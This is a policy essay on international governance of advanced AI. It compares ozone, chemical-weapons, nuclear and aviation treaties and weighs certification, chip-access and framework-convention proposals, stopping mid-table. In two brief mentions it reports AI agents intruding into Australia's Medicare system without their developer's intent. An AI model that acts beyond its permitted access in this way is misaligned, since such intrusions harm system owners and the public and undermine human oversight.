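The Montreal Protocol did not need every country to join at the start. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* counts 46 countries at first, including all the major producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, and universal membership by 2009. Some of those producers had to drop their opposition first. Jehn (2026) lists Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United States among the countries that restricted the chemicals early, and Japan, France, Italy, Britain and the Soviet Union among the opponents.

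The leading chemical companies also went from opposing regulation to supporting it, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont, the American company that dominated world CFC production, came to see an advantage in regulation. CFCs were becoming less profitable, the company faced the threat of American limits, and international rules would open a market for newer and more expensive chemicals.

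It is less clear whether substitutes made the treaty possible or the treaty produced the substitutes. Jehn thinks industry came to support the treaty only after finding substitutes. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, shows that the protocol's restrictions substantially increased research on alternatives. Both can be true, since a company may know of a promising chemical but not spend much on it until a law guarantees buyers. Dugoua's finding is more hopeful for AI because it suggests that a limit could create demand for safety methods that do not yet work well enough.

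The protocol also penalised countries that stayed outside it. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, and threatened to extend this to products made with the chemicals. Each new member shrank the market open to non-members, so a country had more reason to join as others did. In terms of the two-state game, the trade rules moved countries from a prisoner's dilemma towards an assurance game. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports the view of Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, that climate agreements lack this protection against free riders.

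Members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten its limits without writing a new treaty. If they fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide. An amendment agreed in 1990 requires that majority to include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the rule that such decisions bind every party and normally take effect six months after official notice. In London on 29 June 1990, the members replaced a planned halving of the main CFCs with a complete phase-out, and the change was in force by 7 March 1991. Poorer countries received extra time and, from 1990, money from a common fund. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that no state has withdrawn from either ozone treaty.

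Public alarm seems to have mattered less to the Montreal Protocol on ozone depletion than people often assume. In the winter of 1987–88, several months after the United States signed the protocol, an American poll ranked ozone depletion fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, according to Dialogue Earth.

### Which of these conditions AI shares

Advanced AI has few producers, and the best chips for it have even fewer. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who has compared the ozone and climate treaties, stresses that no nation could make significant progress on either problem alone. AI is even more concentrated than the ozone problem in this respect, because the United States could regulate most of the leading developers by itself. But a country that can do so much through its own laws has less need for a treaty.

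The biggest difference between regulating AI and regulating CFCs is the availability of substitutes. Refrigerator buyers did not care which gas kept their food cold, but people who pay for a more capable AI model want the capability, which may be what makes the model dangerous. Specialised systems could replace general ones for some work, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. DuPont expected to earn more from substitutes for CFCs, but it is hard to name an AI company that would earn more from a safer product than from a riskier one. The nearest case is a developer that already tests its models thoroughly and would gain if its rivals had to pay for the same tests.

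Cutting off chip sales could serve as a trade penalty, because a country that cannot buy chips will struggle to build advanced AI. However, the American government has most of the control over these sales and uses it to stay ahead of China. Other states could hardly enforce such a penalty without American help.

The Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening limits would be its easiest feature to copy, since countries would only need to draft one and agree to it. The procedure worked well for CFCs partly because members could measure them in tonnes, so when they changed a number and a date, everyone knew what the new rule meant. There is no comparable unit for measuring the danger of AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that AI moves faster than climate change, involves a wider variety of actors and has more immediate consequences for competition.

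### Consensus and vetoes

Many international bodies adopt a text only if no member objects. This gives the most reluctant state the strongest bargaining position, because the others must weaken the text until that state accepts it or adopt nothing. Chatham House warns that the UN could end up negotiating on AI "to the lowest common denominator". Critics said the same of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the UN's AI panel and dialogue.

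Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are the longest-running example. States have been discussing them since 2014 under a convention on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. In August 2026, the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross were still appealing for bans and restrictions, three years after a similar appeal. Fortune (2026) quotes their warning that "the risks have intensified" and notes that they did not ask for a blanket ban.

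Decisions by majority vote are quicker but place fewer obligations on states. The UN General Assembly created the AI panel by resolution and appointed its members despite American opposition, but it cannot impose safety rules on governments. The Security Council can bind all UN members, but Russia, Britain, France and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, can each veto its resolutions.

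### What officials do not know

Officials cannot easily write rules limiting an ability they have never seen. Companies see it first, often months before release, and have commercial reasons not to disclose what a model can do and security reasons not to disclose its weaknesses. According to Chatham House, most agencies rely on what developers report or on access that developers grant voluntarily.

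Scientists who studied the ozone layer depended less on companies for information. They could measure chlorine in the upper atmosphere without DuPont's permission, and when British researchers in Antarctica found the ozone hole, they published it. But nobody outside an AI company can detect what its unreleased models can do. In the Medicare intrusion, the Australian government likewise waited for the company to tell it what had happened on the government's own system.

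In an international body, a government would first have to learn what its AI companies know, and then decide whether to share it with rival countries. According to Chatham House, China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. American companies would probably resist such checks too.

### Too few experts and too little money

A public body that does get access needs staff who can interpret what they see, and AI companies want to hire the same people. It also needs computing power to run its own tests. Figures from Chatham House give some idea of the imbalance in resources. When Britain set up its AI institute in 2023, it promised £100 million over two years. Industry estimates put capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion in 2026, which is equivalent to spending the institute's two-year sum about every two hours.

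The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because most of the $527 billion pays for buildings and chips, and a regulator does not need to spend as much as the companies it supervises. Bank regulators manage with far less money than banks. But they can demand to see banks' accounts, and they use accounting rules that took generations to develop, while an AI regulator may have to invent its own tests.

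UN bodies start from a weaker position than Britain's institute. They depend on government contributions, and spending cuts have hit them while AI was advancing. Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, reports that Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to overhaul institutions that are struggling to cope in his last address to the General Assembly, on 22 September 2026. Even a finished agreement can fail for lack of follow-up. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Roberts and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter had since worked with the agency to implement it, and the rest faced no consequences.

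### Which harms come first

Governments that want rules on AI may disagree about what those rules should be. Some worry most about catastrophe, others about biased decisions and surveillance, and many poorer countries about having no access to the technology.

Voting may not settle a disagreement about which subject to address first. Suppose there are three groups of states of equal size. The first ranks catastrophe first, then bias, then access. The second ranks bias first, then access, then catastrophe, and the third ranks access first, then catastrophe, then bias. Two of the three groups prefer to deal with catastrophe before bias, two prefer bias before access, and two prefer access before catastrophe, so whichever subject is chosen, a majority would prefer another. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. In practice, whoever controls the agenda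 can decide the result, so states spend time fighting over the agenda. They can also put all three subjects into one text, which then takes longer to negotiate or covers each in less detail.

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, leaders disagreed about whether to restrain AI at all. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports wide support for safeguards and a proposal by Guterres for a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Trump promoted "Super Intelligence" while other leaders pushed for safeguards.

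### What the words mean

States have not settled which AI systems count as advanced, what counts as losing control of one, or how serious an incident must be before anyone has to report it. These questions are now a bigger obstacle than the meaning of "AI system", because several laws have adopted the OECD's definition. The American decision to call all AI "super intelligence" adds to the confusion.

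States can also agree on a word while disagreeing about what it means. Roberts and colleagues give the example of fairness in AI, which every G20 member supports. The EU was moving to ban facial recognition in the name of fairness, while China permitted systems that recognise people's ethnicity in the name of social stability. States can sign quickly when the wording is vague, but they still have to argue about its meaning when someone tries to apply it.

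Negotiators do not always need a perfect definition. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a general ban with lists of chemicals that inspectors monitor, and members can update the lists. But its definition of a chemical weapon depends on what people intend to do with a chemical, and intent is a poor guide to AI accidents, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Medicare without the company intending it.

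### Too many places to talk

Four international bodies have written technical standards for AI, so a company can look for the one whose standards suit it best. Roberts and colleagues call this "forum shopping". Governments do this too. China prefers the UN and has proposed its own organisation, while the United States would rather deal with China directly. A government that dislikes where one discussion is heading can move its effort elsewhere, and the body it leaves loses authority.

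Small countries cannot take part effectively in several forums at once. A foreign ministry with two people working on technology cannot send them to meetings in Geneva, Paris, Shanghai and New York and also have them read the documents. Emrys Schoemaker argues in The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026) that competition between American, Chinese and UN models pushes states with limited capacity to align with a powerful bloc, leaving them fewer real choices. He recommends that they cooperate regionally and pool resources.

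Overlap between institutions lets work continue in one when another is blocked. The network of AI institutes can compare tests while UN members argue about mandates, but nobody is responsible for turning the results into a rule.

### Company lobbying

A company affected by a new rule can spend heavily to change it, while each member of the public has only a small stake in any one clause. The imbalance is larger in technical negotiations because officials need information from the companies. Chatham House cites a report that the digital industry's annual spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, to $175 million. France and Germany also pressed successfully for weaker duties on general-purpose models in the AI Act, citing competitiveness. They may have done so without direction from companies, since a country that hopes to have an AI industry often wants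 what the companies want.

Lobbyists can also use international rivalry. Roberts and colleagues describe industry figures who invoke an arms race to argue for more public money and less regulation at home. Governments that believe them also become less willing to accept international limits.

The ozone case shows that industry opposition to regulation can end. Chemical companies resisted a binding treaty until it suited them, and then helped it succeed. Several AI companies now ask for some form of regulation. A good test of their sincerity is whether they support a specific duty that would burden them, though even then they may favor rules that hurt their competitors more.

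### Three barriers, and how they have held up

Roberts and colleagues divide these obstacles, which reinforce one another, into problems between states and problems inside institutions. No authority stands above states, so each must worry about whether others will keep an agreement. That worry is greater with AI because states see the technology as a source of economic and military advantage. International institutions are supposed to reduce the worry by helping states communicate and monitor one another, but many date from a time with fewer states and simpler problems, and they have adapted badly. Even when an institution works, disagreement over priorities makes it hard to decide what it should do.

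They conclude that a powerful central agency is unrealistic and might be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. They would rather strengthen existing bodies, with a clearer division of work and a trusted source of expert advice. Their model is climate policy after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, when more of the effort shifted to cities, companies and national governments.

The events of 2025 and 2026 support what Roberts and colleagues wrote about competition between states and slow institutions. The United States and China agreed to talk and to set up an incident channel, but neither has accepted a limit. Roberts and colleagues also warned that Council of Europe conventions tend to be ratified slowly, and two years after the Council's AI convention opened for signature, only the EU had ratified it.

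One article was too pessimistic about creating an expert panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It argued that the new panel would lack the decades of cooperation that had prepared the original. The UN created its AI panel about sixteen months after the article appeared, and the panel had a preliminary report ready in July 2026. It could move quickly partly because it has no power over anyone. The article also suggested that the OECD could supply expert work for other bodies. This has partly come true, since the OECD now runs the reporting scheme for the G7's AI code of conduct.

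Britain and the EU still disagree about which AI risks to prioritize, but their positions have changed. In 2024 Roberts and colleagues wrote that Britain focused on long-term dangers and the EU on present harms. Since then Britain has dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name, refused to sign the Paris statement and, under Burnham, resumed warning about losing control of AI. The EU has enforced its rules on large-scale risks while postponing others. An international institution that takes five years to negotiate would have to survive several such changes.

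The weakest part of Roberts and colleagues' argument is their remedy, a loose set of bodies rather than a single agency. Such a set can adapt more easily, but so far the number of bodies has grown faster than their coordination. Roberts and colleagues observe that climate policy took decades of failure before it changed course, and there may not be that much time to regulate advanced AI.

### The reply that states have done this before

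*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and can and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü is a Turkish diplomat who led the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. Robinson had already called for "binding, globally agreed regulations" after the Seoul summit in 2024, in a statement published by The Elders, the group of former leaders that she then chaired.

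History gives a good deal of support to the view that international cooperation can work. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both backed the campaign that eradicated smallpox. By 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

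The most striking case of fast action came while Üzümcü led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In August 2013, Syrian forces killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus. Within two months, Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under American and Russian pressure, and by the following June the last of its declared chemicals had left the country. This took ten months, whereas the organisation's founding treaty had taken 29 years. But Syria had hidden part of its programme, and it used chemical weapons again.

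These successes show that global governance can work, but they are weaker evidence that it will work in time for AI. Governments had seen Hiroshima before they wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Smallpox had been killing people for centuries before it was eradicated, and no industry made money from it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI would need coordination beyond anything arms control achieved, because the rewards for continuing are so large and the obstacles to enforcement so serious. That conclusion depends on the paper's own assessment of how intense those pressures are, but it seems right that AI would be harder to coordinate on, since most states that gave up the option of nuclear weapons did not think they were also giving up economic growth.

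In September 2025 they both backed an appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit the most dangerous uses of AI. The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN* reports that the appeal's supporters also pointed to past successes in cooperation. By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

### Are institutions slow, or are states unwilling?

The chemical weapons talks suggest that international institutions are slow because of what their members want, not because of the institutions themselves. Negotiators in Geneva worked by consensus for more than two decades with little result. Then the two most powerful members changed their positions. The Soviet Union accepted inspections at short notice in 1987, and in 1991 the United States gave up its wish to keep a small stockpile until others had disarmed. The text was ready in 1992, under the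 same consensus rule.

Governments reached the agreement on early warning of nuclear accidents about six months after Chernobyl, because almost all of them wanted it. Finlay (2026) contends in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the roadmap for AI risks already exists. If she is right, governments mainly lack the will to follow it.

Procedures still matter, because they determine how many unwilling states it takes to stop the rest. In 1996 India blocked a complete ban on nuclear tests in the same Geneva forum. Other countries took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. But the ban could enter into force only after 44 named countries ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. No single country could block the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. States signed it fourteen months after Canada proposed it, and it was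 in force by 1999, although the United States, China and Russia did not join.

The delay in reaching a first agreement on AI is therefore mostly due to a lack of political will, and the will of a few powerful states matters most. Better institutions could not make the Trump administration accept a limit that it opposes. They would help more once an agreement existed, by letting members change it in months, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did in 1990. They could also make governments more willing to act by giving them trustworthy evidence of danger.

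Ovadya was right that existing institutions would not move fast enough, at least up to the end of 2026. A faster institution would not solve the whole problem, though. Chatham House expects that serious governance of AI may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing is worse for governments than working together. Waiting for a crisis is a poor plan if the first one could be very large. Governments could at least negotiate much of an agreement's text beforehand. IAEA members finished the notification treaty quickly in 1986 partly because experts had drafted guidelines on the subject before the Chernobyl reactor exploded.

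## How could an international body certify or license AI development?

In *International AI Institutions*, a review for the Institute for Law and AI, Maas and Villalobos (2023) counted 49 proposals for international AI bodies and sorted them into seven models by the body's main job: building scientific agreement, building political agreement, coordinating national rules, enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies, running joint research or sharing the benefits of AI. Enforcement bodies, often called an "IAEA for AI", were especially popular. Few people had proposed a body for emergencies, but the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in 2026 comes closest to that model.

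Ho and colleagues proposed four institutions, and named the main difficulties with each.

| Institution | Job | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish a scientific position on what advanced AI can do and what risks it carries | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set international standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance | Keeping standards up to date; persuading states to join |
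| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced systems | The same systems can do harm; many countries lack the infrastructure to use them |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers computing power and access to models for safety work | Companies may refuse access; the project may draw safety researchers away from them |

The UN's scientific panel now does much of the commission's job. No existing body does the governance organisation's, and most of the designs below are meant to fill that gap. Some would only certify states or companies, while others would require a licence to build or run certain systems.

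### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues proposed jurisdictional certification, in which an International AI Organization would certify that a state's AI rules and enforcement meet an agreed minimum. Each country would keep its own AI regulator, and the organization's staff would examine that regulator instead of the companies.

The organisation would first agree on minimum standards with national regulators. In one version, every state would have to issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for each model trained with more than a set amount of computing, for example 10^24 operations, and would have to file its plans before training began. Companies that train such models would need a second licence, which would depend partly on how well they protect their systems. Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need a third, and could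 not rent computing power to anyone unlicensed, so an unlicensed developer would struggle to get enough computing power to train a model above the threshold.

Auditors would then check whether a state had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them. If they were satisfied, the organisation would certify the state. The organisation could not punish a state that failed. Other countries would do that through their own trade laws, by refusing to import AI products from uncertified states and goods whose supply chains involved AI from those states. They could also stop selling chips and models to uncertified states.

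A state that punishes a rule-breaker usually loses some trade, so each state would rather leave the punishing to others. To address this, Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only states whose laws already restrict trade with uncertified states. A state that failed to enforce those restrictions would then risk losing its own certificate. They acknowledge that if a state with a very large market left the arrangement, others might also leave instead of cutting off trade with it.

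### What aviation and banking show

The design borrows from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how well each member state supervises its airlines and airports. ICAO publishes the results but cannot ground airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessments against ICAO's standards and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States. In May 2021, the FAA found that Mexico's regulator fell short. Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but could not add new ones until September 2023, after Mexico had changed its laws. Countries can also get help with supervision. After ICAO found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

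Trager and colleagues point out that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, the year governments agreed to create ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Flying has become far safer, but we cannot tell from these figures how much ICAO contributed, because aircraft, engines and navigation also improved greatly.

Aviation also shows how a respected regulator can fail. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An auditor who looked at American laws and staffing would have found one of the strongest systems in the world. An AI regulator would probably rely on companies even more heavily, since they employ most of the experts. If an international body certified that regulator, people in other countries could trust it more than they should.

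Aircraft are also easier to certify than AI models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that AI abilities change so quickly that what a pre-release test needs to cover keeps shifting, and that experts disagree more about what to measure than about airworthiness. Some aviation practices should transfer better. *Beyond Training* (2026) highlights a proposal to separate incident reporting from legal liability, as aviation does, and to use independent investigators. Companies are more likely to report incidents honestly if the reports cannot be used to hold them liable.

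The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, has a harsher method. It assesses countries against 40 recommendations on their laws and 11 tests of whether those laws work. Countries that do badly go on a grey list or, in the worst cases, a black list. FATF imposes no fines, but a 2021 working paper from the International Monetary Fund estimated that grey-listing reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its annual output.

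This pressure changes laws. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. It is much less clear that the pressure reduces money laundering, which criminals try to hide. FATF's own 2022 review found that many countries had good laws but applied them poorly. States seem to have learned to meet the requirements that are easiest to meet, and an AI organisation should expect the same.

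Who does the punishing also differs. A bank avoids a grey-listed country because it fears fines and lost business if it handles dirty money. A company buying a cheap AI model from an uncertified country may see no risk to itself, so governments would have to enforce the ban. They would have some reason to try, since a 2022 study by Hoffman and others, cited by Trager and colleagues, found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects but that those with trade or finance provisions did best.

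### An imaginary state fails its audit

Suppose Norvia, a medium-sized country, has one successful AI company and two large data centres. Its parliament has copied the model licensing law word for word. The auditors nevertheless refuse to certify Norvia, because its regulator has eight staff, none of whom can test a model, and licensed the company based on a letter from the company's lawyers.

Certified countries now apply their trade laws. A foreign hospital chain has to stop using the Norvian company's diagnostic model, and a shipment of chips for a third data centre is stopped at port. But a Norvian factory that used the same model to design engine parts keeps exporting them, because the parts show no trace of the software. Customs officers could demand a declaration but would have little means of checking it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical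 goods. The penalties would therefore affect chips and openly sold AI services but miss many other uses.

Norvia might challenge the ban at the World Trade Organization. Trade law lets states restrict imports to protect life, health or national security, but judges may ask how much a measure contributes to its aim and whether a less restrictive one was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think a ban based on international standards would probably survive a challenge if it worked. Norvia's lawyers could use the hidden engine parts to argue that the ban did not work. A final ruling might also take a long time, since the WTO's appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019.

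Norvia's quickest remedy would be to ask the international organisation to monitor the company on its behalf, while Norvian courts still imposed any penalties. This would be cheaper than building an expert agency from nothing, though foreign staff would see inside the country's most valuable company. Norvia could instead train its own regulator and apply again in a year or two. Either option seems better than losing most of its export market.

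These penalties would be harder to impose on the United States. In early December 2026 it had no federal licensing law for AI developers, and its newest safety commitments were voluntary, so it would probably fail an honest audit. Other countries would then have to give up the best models in the world, which would immediately hurt their own businesses. They could hardly threaten to withhold chips that American companies design. The design that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 depends on leading AI states adopting licensing and liability laws, which they thought likely to happen soon. It could raise standards in states like Norvia, but it gives other countries little power over the United States, the country that matters most.

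### Secrets, votes and armies

Leaving inspection to national regulators protects company secrets, but the people who write the standards may need some of those secrets too. Suppose an American company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power. A threshold based on computing power should then fall, but an official who explained why would reveal to every rival that the method exists. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing from the IAEA, whose director general and a few staff receive some national intelligence in private briefings. The international body could also adopt a standard on a state's recommendation, without hearing the technical reasons. Neither China nor the United States seems likely to accept the other's limits on those terms.

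Thresholds would go out of date quickly even without secrets. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. Part of the fall comes from better algorithms, which let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations and so stay under a fixed limit. Meanwhile, the most advanced models use more computing. GPT-4, released before the certification proposal, had already used about twenty times the 10^24 operations in the proposal's example. Regulators who never changed the threshold would end up licensing hundreds of ordinary models and missing some dangerous ones.

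Leading AI states would probably refuse to join a body in which every country had an equal say. The IAEA's founders faced a similar problem, and its statute reserves board seats for the ten members most advanced in atomic energy. Trager and colleagues consider a comparable arrangement for AI, with the seats changing hands as countries advance. This would keep powerful states interested, but it would also give the governments closest to the big AI companies the most influence over what those companies must do.

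The proposal covers only civilian AI. It leaves out systems built under a state's direct authority for its armed forces or intelligence services, because arms control is slow and often fails. Trager and colleagues hope that civilian rules will still influence military practice, since armies buy so much civilian technology. But a government could take over a risky project and call it military, and the organisation would have no right to ask about it.

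### Chips as the reward for joining

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), by the Cambridge researcher Belfield, proposes a more valuable reward for states with good rules, which is access to the most advanced AI chips. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor companies and large data centres, and help countries benefit from AI. Members of a linked Secure Chips Agreement could sell large quantities of these chips only to states that the agency found compliant.

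The model is the IAEA paired with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members may export nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states only under IAEA safeguards. Belfield's agency would look at companies and their machines more directly than the certification scheme would, although he sees this as a difference of degree.

Chips suit this purpose because few companies can make them and buyers need a steady supply. A country could stockpile this year's chips, but within a few years its developers would fall behind rivals with newer ones. Belfield estimates that the agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so it would not affect phones, cars or ordinary computers. Sellers could begin with a register of who owns each chip, using reports from six companies, including Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

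Chinese chips could weaken the incentive to join, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state would gain 100 points from the best chips and lose 30 by meeting the safety rules. If it can get no other good chips, joining leaves it with 70 points instead of none. If China sells it chips worth 60 points without conditions, it still does better by joining. If the Chinese chips are worth 80, it does better outside.

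Chinese chips could therefore undermine the agreement without matching the best ones, as long as they came close enough that the difference mattered less than the burden of complying. Stricter safety rules would increase that burden, so Chinese chips would reach that point sooner. In 2024 Belfield thought a fully Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. American officials still said something similar in November 2026, but by then Chinese buyers were ordering few of the American chips they were allowed to have.

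China's position is awkward for the scheme. Belfield argues that it would treat China better than existing export controls do, because it offers a way to regain access to chips. Yet he also thinks the agency would more likely start among American allies, without China, and China cannot earn a certificate from a body it may not join. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report, gives some idea of how Beijing might receive the offer. It associates export controls with a "zero-sum game mindset" that leaves less room for cooperation, and proposes a central role for the United Nations instead. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who co-led the report with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also helped write the certification proposal, so people who want shared standards do not necessarily want to enforce them by controlling access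 to chips.

Belfield admits that restrictions also encourage smuggling and divide the world into countries that are allowed to have a powerful technology and countries that are not. He expected big chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent conditions. The United States has so far preferred to bargain. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups for chip purchases, mostly by how much it trusted them. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May and made separate deals with the Gulf states. An American government that can trade chips for investment or diplomatic favours may not want an international agency to decide who gets the chips.

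### How far the comparison with uranium goes

Belfield's scheme treats chips rather like uranium, and many other writers have looked to nuclear history for guidance. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 such works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. The table draws on her review and on Belfield's comparison of the supply chains.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Each type of controlled equipment has between 6 and 59 makers | Many steps in making the best chips have one to three companies |
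| Finding it | Uranium and plutonium are radioactive | Chips are not |
| Amount needed | Physics sets a minimum for a bomb | Better algorithms keep lowering the computing needed |
| Copying the result | A second bomb needs more material | A trained model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy |
| Who builds it | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Agreement on the danger | Widespread after Hiroshima | Experts and governments still disagree |

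The comparison with nuclear controls works best before a model is trained. Training requires a huge building that uses a lot of electricity and is full of chips from a few suppliers, and a government can control those at least as easily as it can control centrifuges. The comparison works badly after training, because an agreement on chips could stop a state from building a dangerous model but not from running a stolen one, which takes far fewer chips. Some of the best Chinese models don't even have to be stolen, since anyone can download them.

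The nuclear system is also a poor model for AI because its inspections focus on the wrong states. The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards but largely exempts the five recognised nuclear powers. An AI agency built the same way would inspect Norvia but not American or Chinese developers.

Hatz thinks the comparison is useful despite such differences, because it is instructive to know why a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and old proposals for controlling the bomb make bold ideas for AI easier to discuss. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The United States and China have reached no comparable understanding about AI. If Boudreaux and colleagues are right, a treaty that copied the NPT's text would lack the conditions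 that made the original work.

### A treaty that grows

Certification and chip agreements depend on states agreeing on fairly detailed standards. A framework convention would let them agree on aims first and leave the details to later protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, proposes one for AI. The paper lists nine possible subjects for protocols, including access to AI, concentration of power and military use, and puts public safety first.

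The safety protocol would sort AI systems by the danger they pose to the world:

- If the risk is negligible, states need no common rules.
- If it is manageable, anyone who develops or uses the system needs a national licence that meets common standards.
- If it is tolerable but serious, only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system.
- If it is unacceptable, nobody may build the system until better safeguards exist.

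A council of governments would set the boundaries between these levels, and a scientific commission would judge where each kind of system belonged. An agency would write the licensing standards and monitor states, and another body would settle disputes. If AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, most systems would need little or no international control. If AI abilities advanced much faster than safeguards, many more systems would be restricted to laboratories or prohibited, with no new treaty needed. The duty not to allow unacceptable systems would apply to anything under a state's effective control, which on paper includes its army, even though the certification scheme does not.

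The whole structure depends on measuring risk, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues say the methods are at an early stage. They cite a standard from nuclear power, where the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core should typically be below one in 10,000 a year. With roughly 400 reactors worldwide, that allows one such accident every 25 years on average. Most would harm only one region, whereas an AI catastrophe might harm everyone. The risks from separate AI systems also add up. If twenty systems each carried an independent one-in-10,000 chance of global disaster a year, the total would be about one in 500. Regulators would therefore need to limit the combined risk as well as the risk from each system, and nobody can yet measure either.

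When estimates differ, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have regulators use the most cautious end of the reasonable range. This rule is sensible when the harm would be irreversible, and it gives developers a reason to fund better measurements. But it also makes the choice of experts very important. If one credible scientist puts the risk at one in a million and another at one in a hundred, the decision depends on whether the second estimate counts as reasonable. Companies would lobby to exclude it, and a government that wanted to hold back a rival would lobby to keep it in.

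States might also accept only the easy parts. A government could sign the convention and join a protocol on sharing benefits, but stay out of the one on safety. The United States ratified the 1992 climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which added binding targets. A framework can also lead quickly to firm limits, as the ozone treaties show. Cass-Beggs and colleagues list how to persuade states to join, and how to verify and enforce the rules, among the questions still open.

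### Building the most dangerous systems together

The joint laboratory is the most ambitious part of the plan. If only the laboratory may build the riskiest systems, companies and countries cannot compete to build them, and the laboratory can stop when its safeguards look inadequate. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", but rival countries can work together much more easily at CERN because its physicists do not produce anything that armies badly want.

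Belfield prefers a project that the United States would lead with its allies and the main Western AI companies, and he considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. Compared with a purely private project and a purely national one, he ranks the allied project first on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and the low ranking for feasibility looks right. He expected rising costs to push companies and governments towards sharing, but in 2026 the largest cloud companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on their own data centres and showed little sign of needing partners.

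Putting all advanced AI development in one laboratory would be dangerous because whoever controlled it would control the most powerful technology in the world, and a spy would need to get into only one building. Maas and Villalobos report that Kaushik and Korda object to a smaller proposal, a single large project on safety research. They argue that AI researchers do not agree on what making AI safe would mean, so the project would lack the clear goal that the Manhattan Project had.

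Governments considered a similar monopoly in 1946, when the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would have run all dangerous nuclear activities. According to work by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. An American-led AI laboratory would be even harder for China to accept, because the Baruch Plan at least offered the Soviet Union a place in the authority.

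## Could states agree to limit or ban the most capable systems?

Licences and certificates would let companies keep building more capable AI as long as they followed the rules. Some researchers, politicians and company heads want to go further and limit how capable AI may become, at least for a while. Their proposals differ in what they would forbid and what regulators would have to measure.

| Limit | What it would forbid | What regulators would measure | When it would change |
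|---|---|---|---|
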